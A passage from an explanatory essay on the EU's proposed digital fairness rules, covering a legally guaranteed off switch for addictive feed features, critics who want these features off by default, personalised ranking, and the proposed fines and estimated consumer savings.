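The switch would also address some of the complaints about autonomy. It would give her a real opportunity she lacks now, since she could turn off the scroll on a Saturday morning to carry out her considered wish to sleep on weeknights. Because the law would guarantee the switch, she wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. A separate article forbids undermining these rules, including through interface design, which might stop a company from hiding the switch or repeatedly prompting her to turn the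 scroll back on.

Critics object that the features would stay on until users acted. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called the opt-out a "historic mistake". Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member, told The Brussels Times that these apps are designed to undermine the choice that the switch depends on. Her Social Democratic group wants addictive features to stay off unless a user explicitly agrees to them.

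The critics seem right, because an off switch helps only people who overcome the inertia that autoplay relies on, and those who most need it may be the least likely to look for it. If the features were off by default for everyone, a person who wants an endless feed on a long train journey could turn it on in a few seconds, which weakens the objection that this default treats adults like children. She would lose far less by doing so than the baker loses by never finding the off switch.

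Neither default would remove upsetting posts from the top of the feed at night, because the ranking would stay the same. The Social Democrats' other demand, that recommendations should not be personalised unless the user asks, would come closer. An unpersonalised feed couldn't learn what keeps the baker in particular awake, though it could still learn what keeps most people awake.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border violations. In its impact assessment, it estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses each year, and Domínguez de Olazábal notes that this figure includes the value of lost time. So the Commission would count the baker's evening as a loss even though she spent no money. In early December 2026 the Parliament and the Council still had to approve the proposal, and its rules would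 apply only 12 months after it entered into force.
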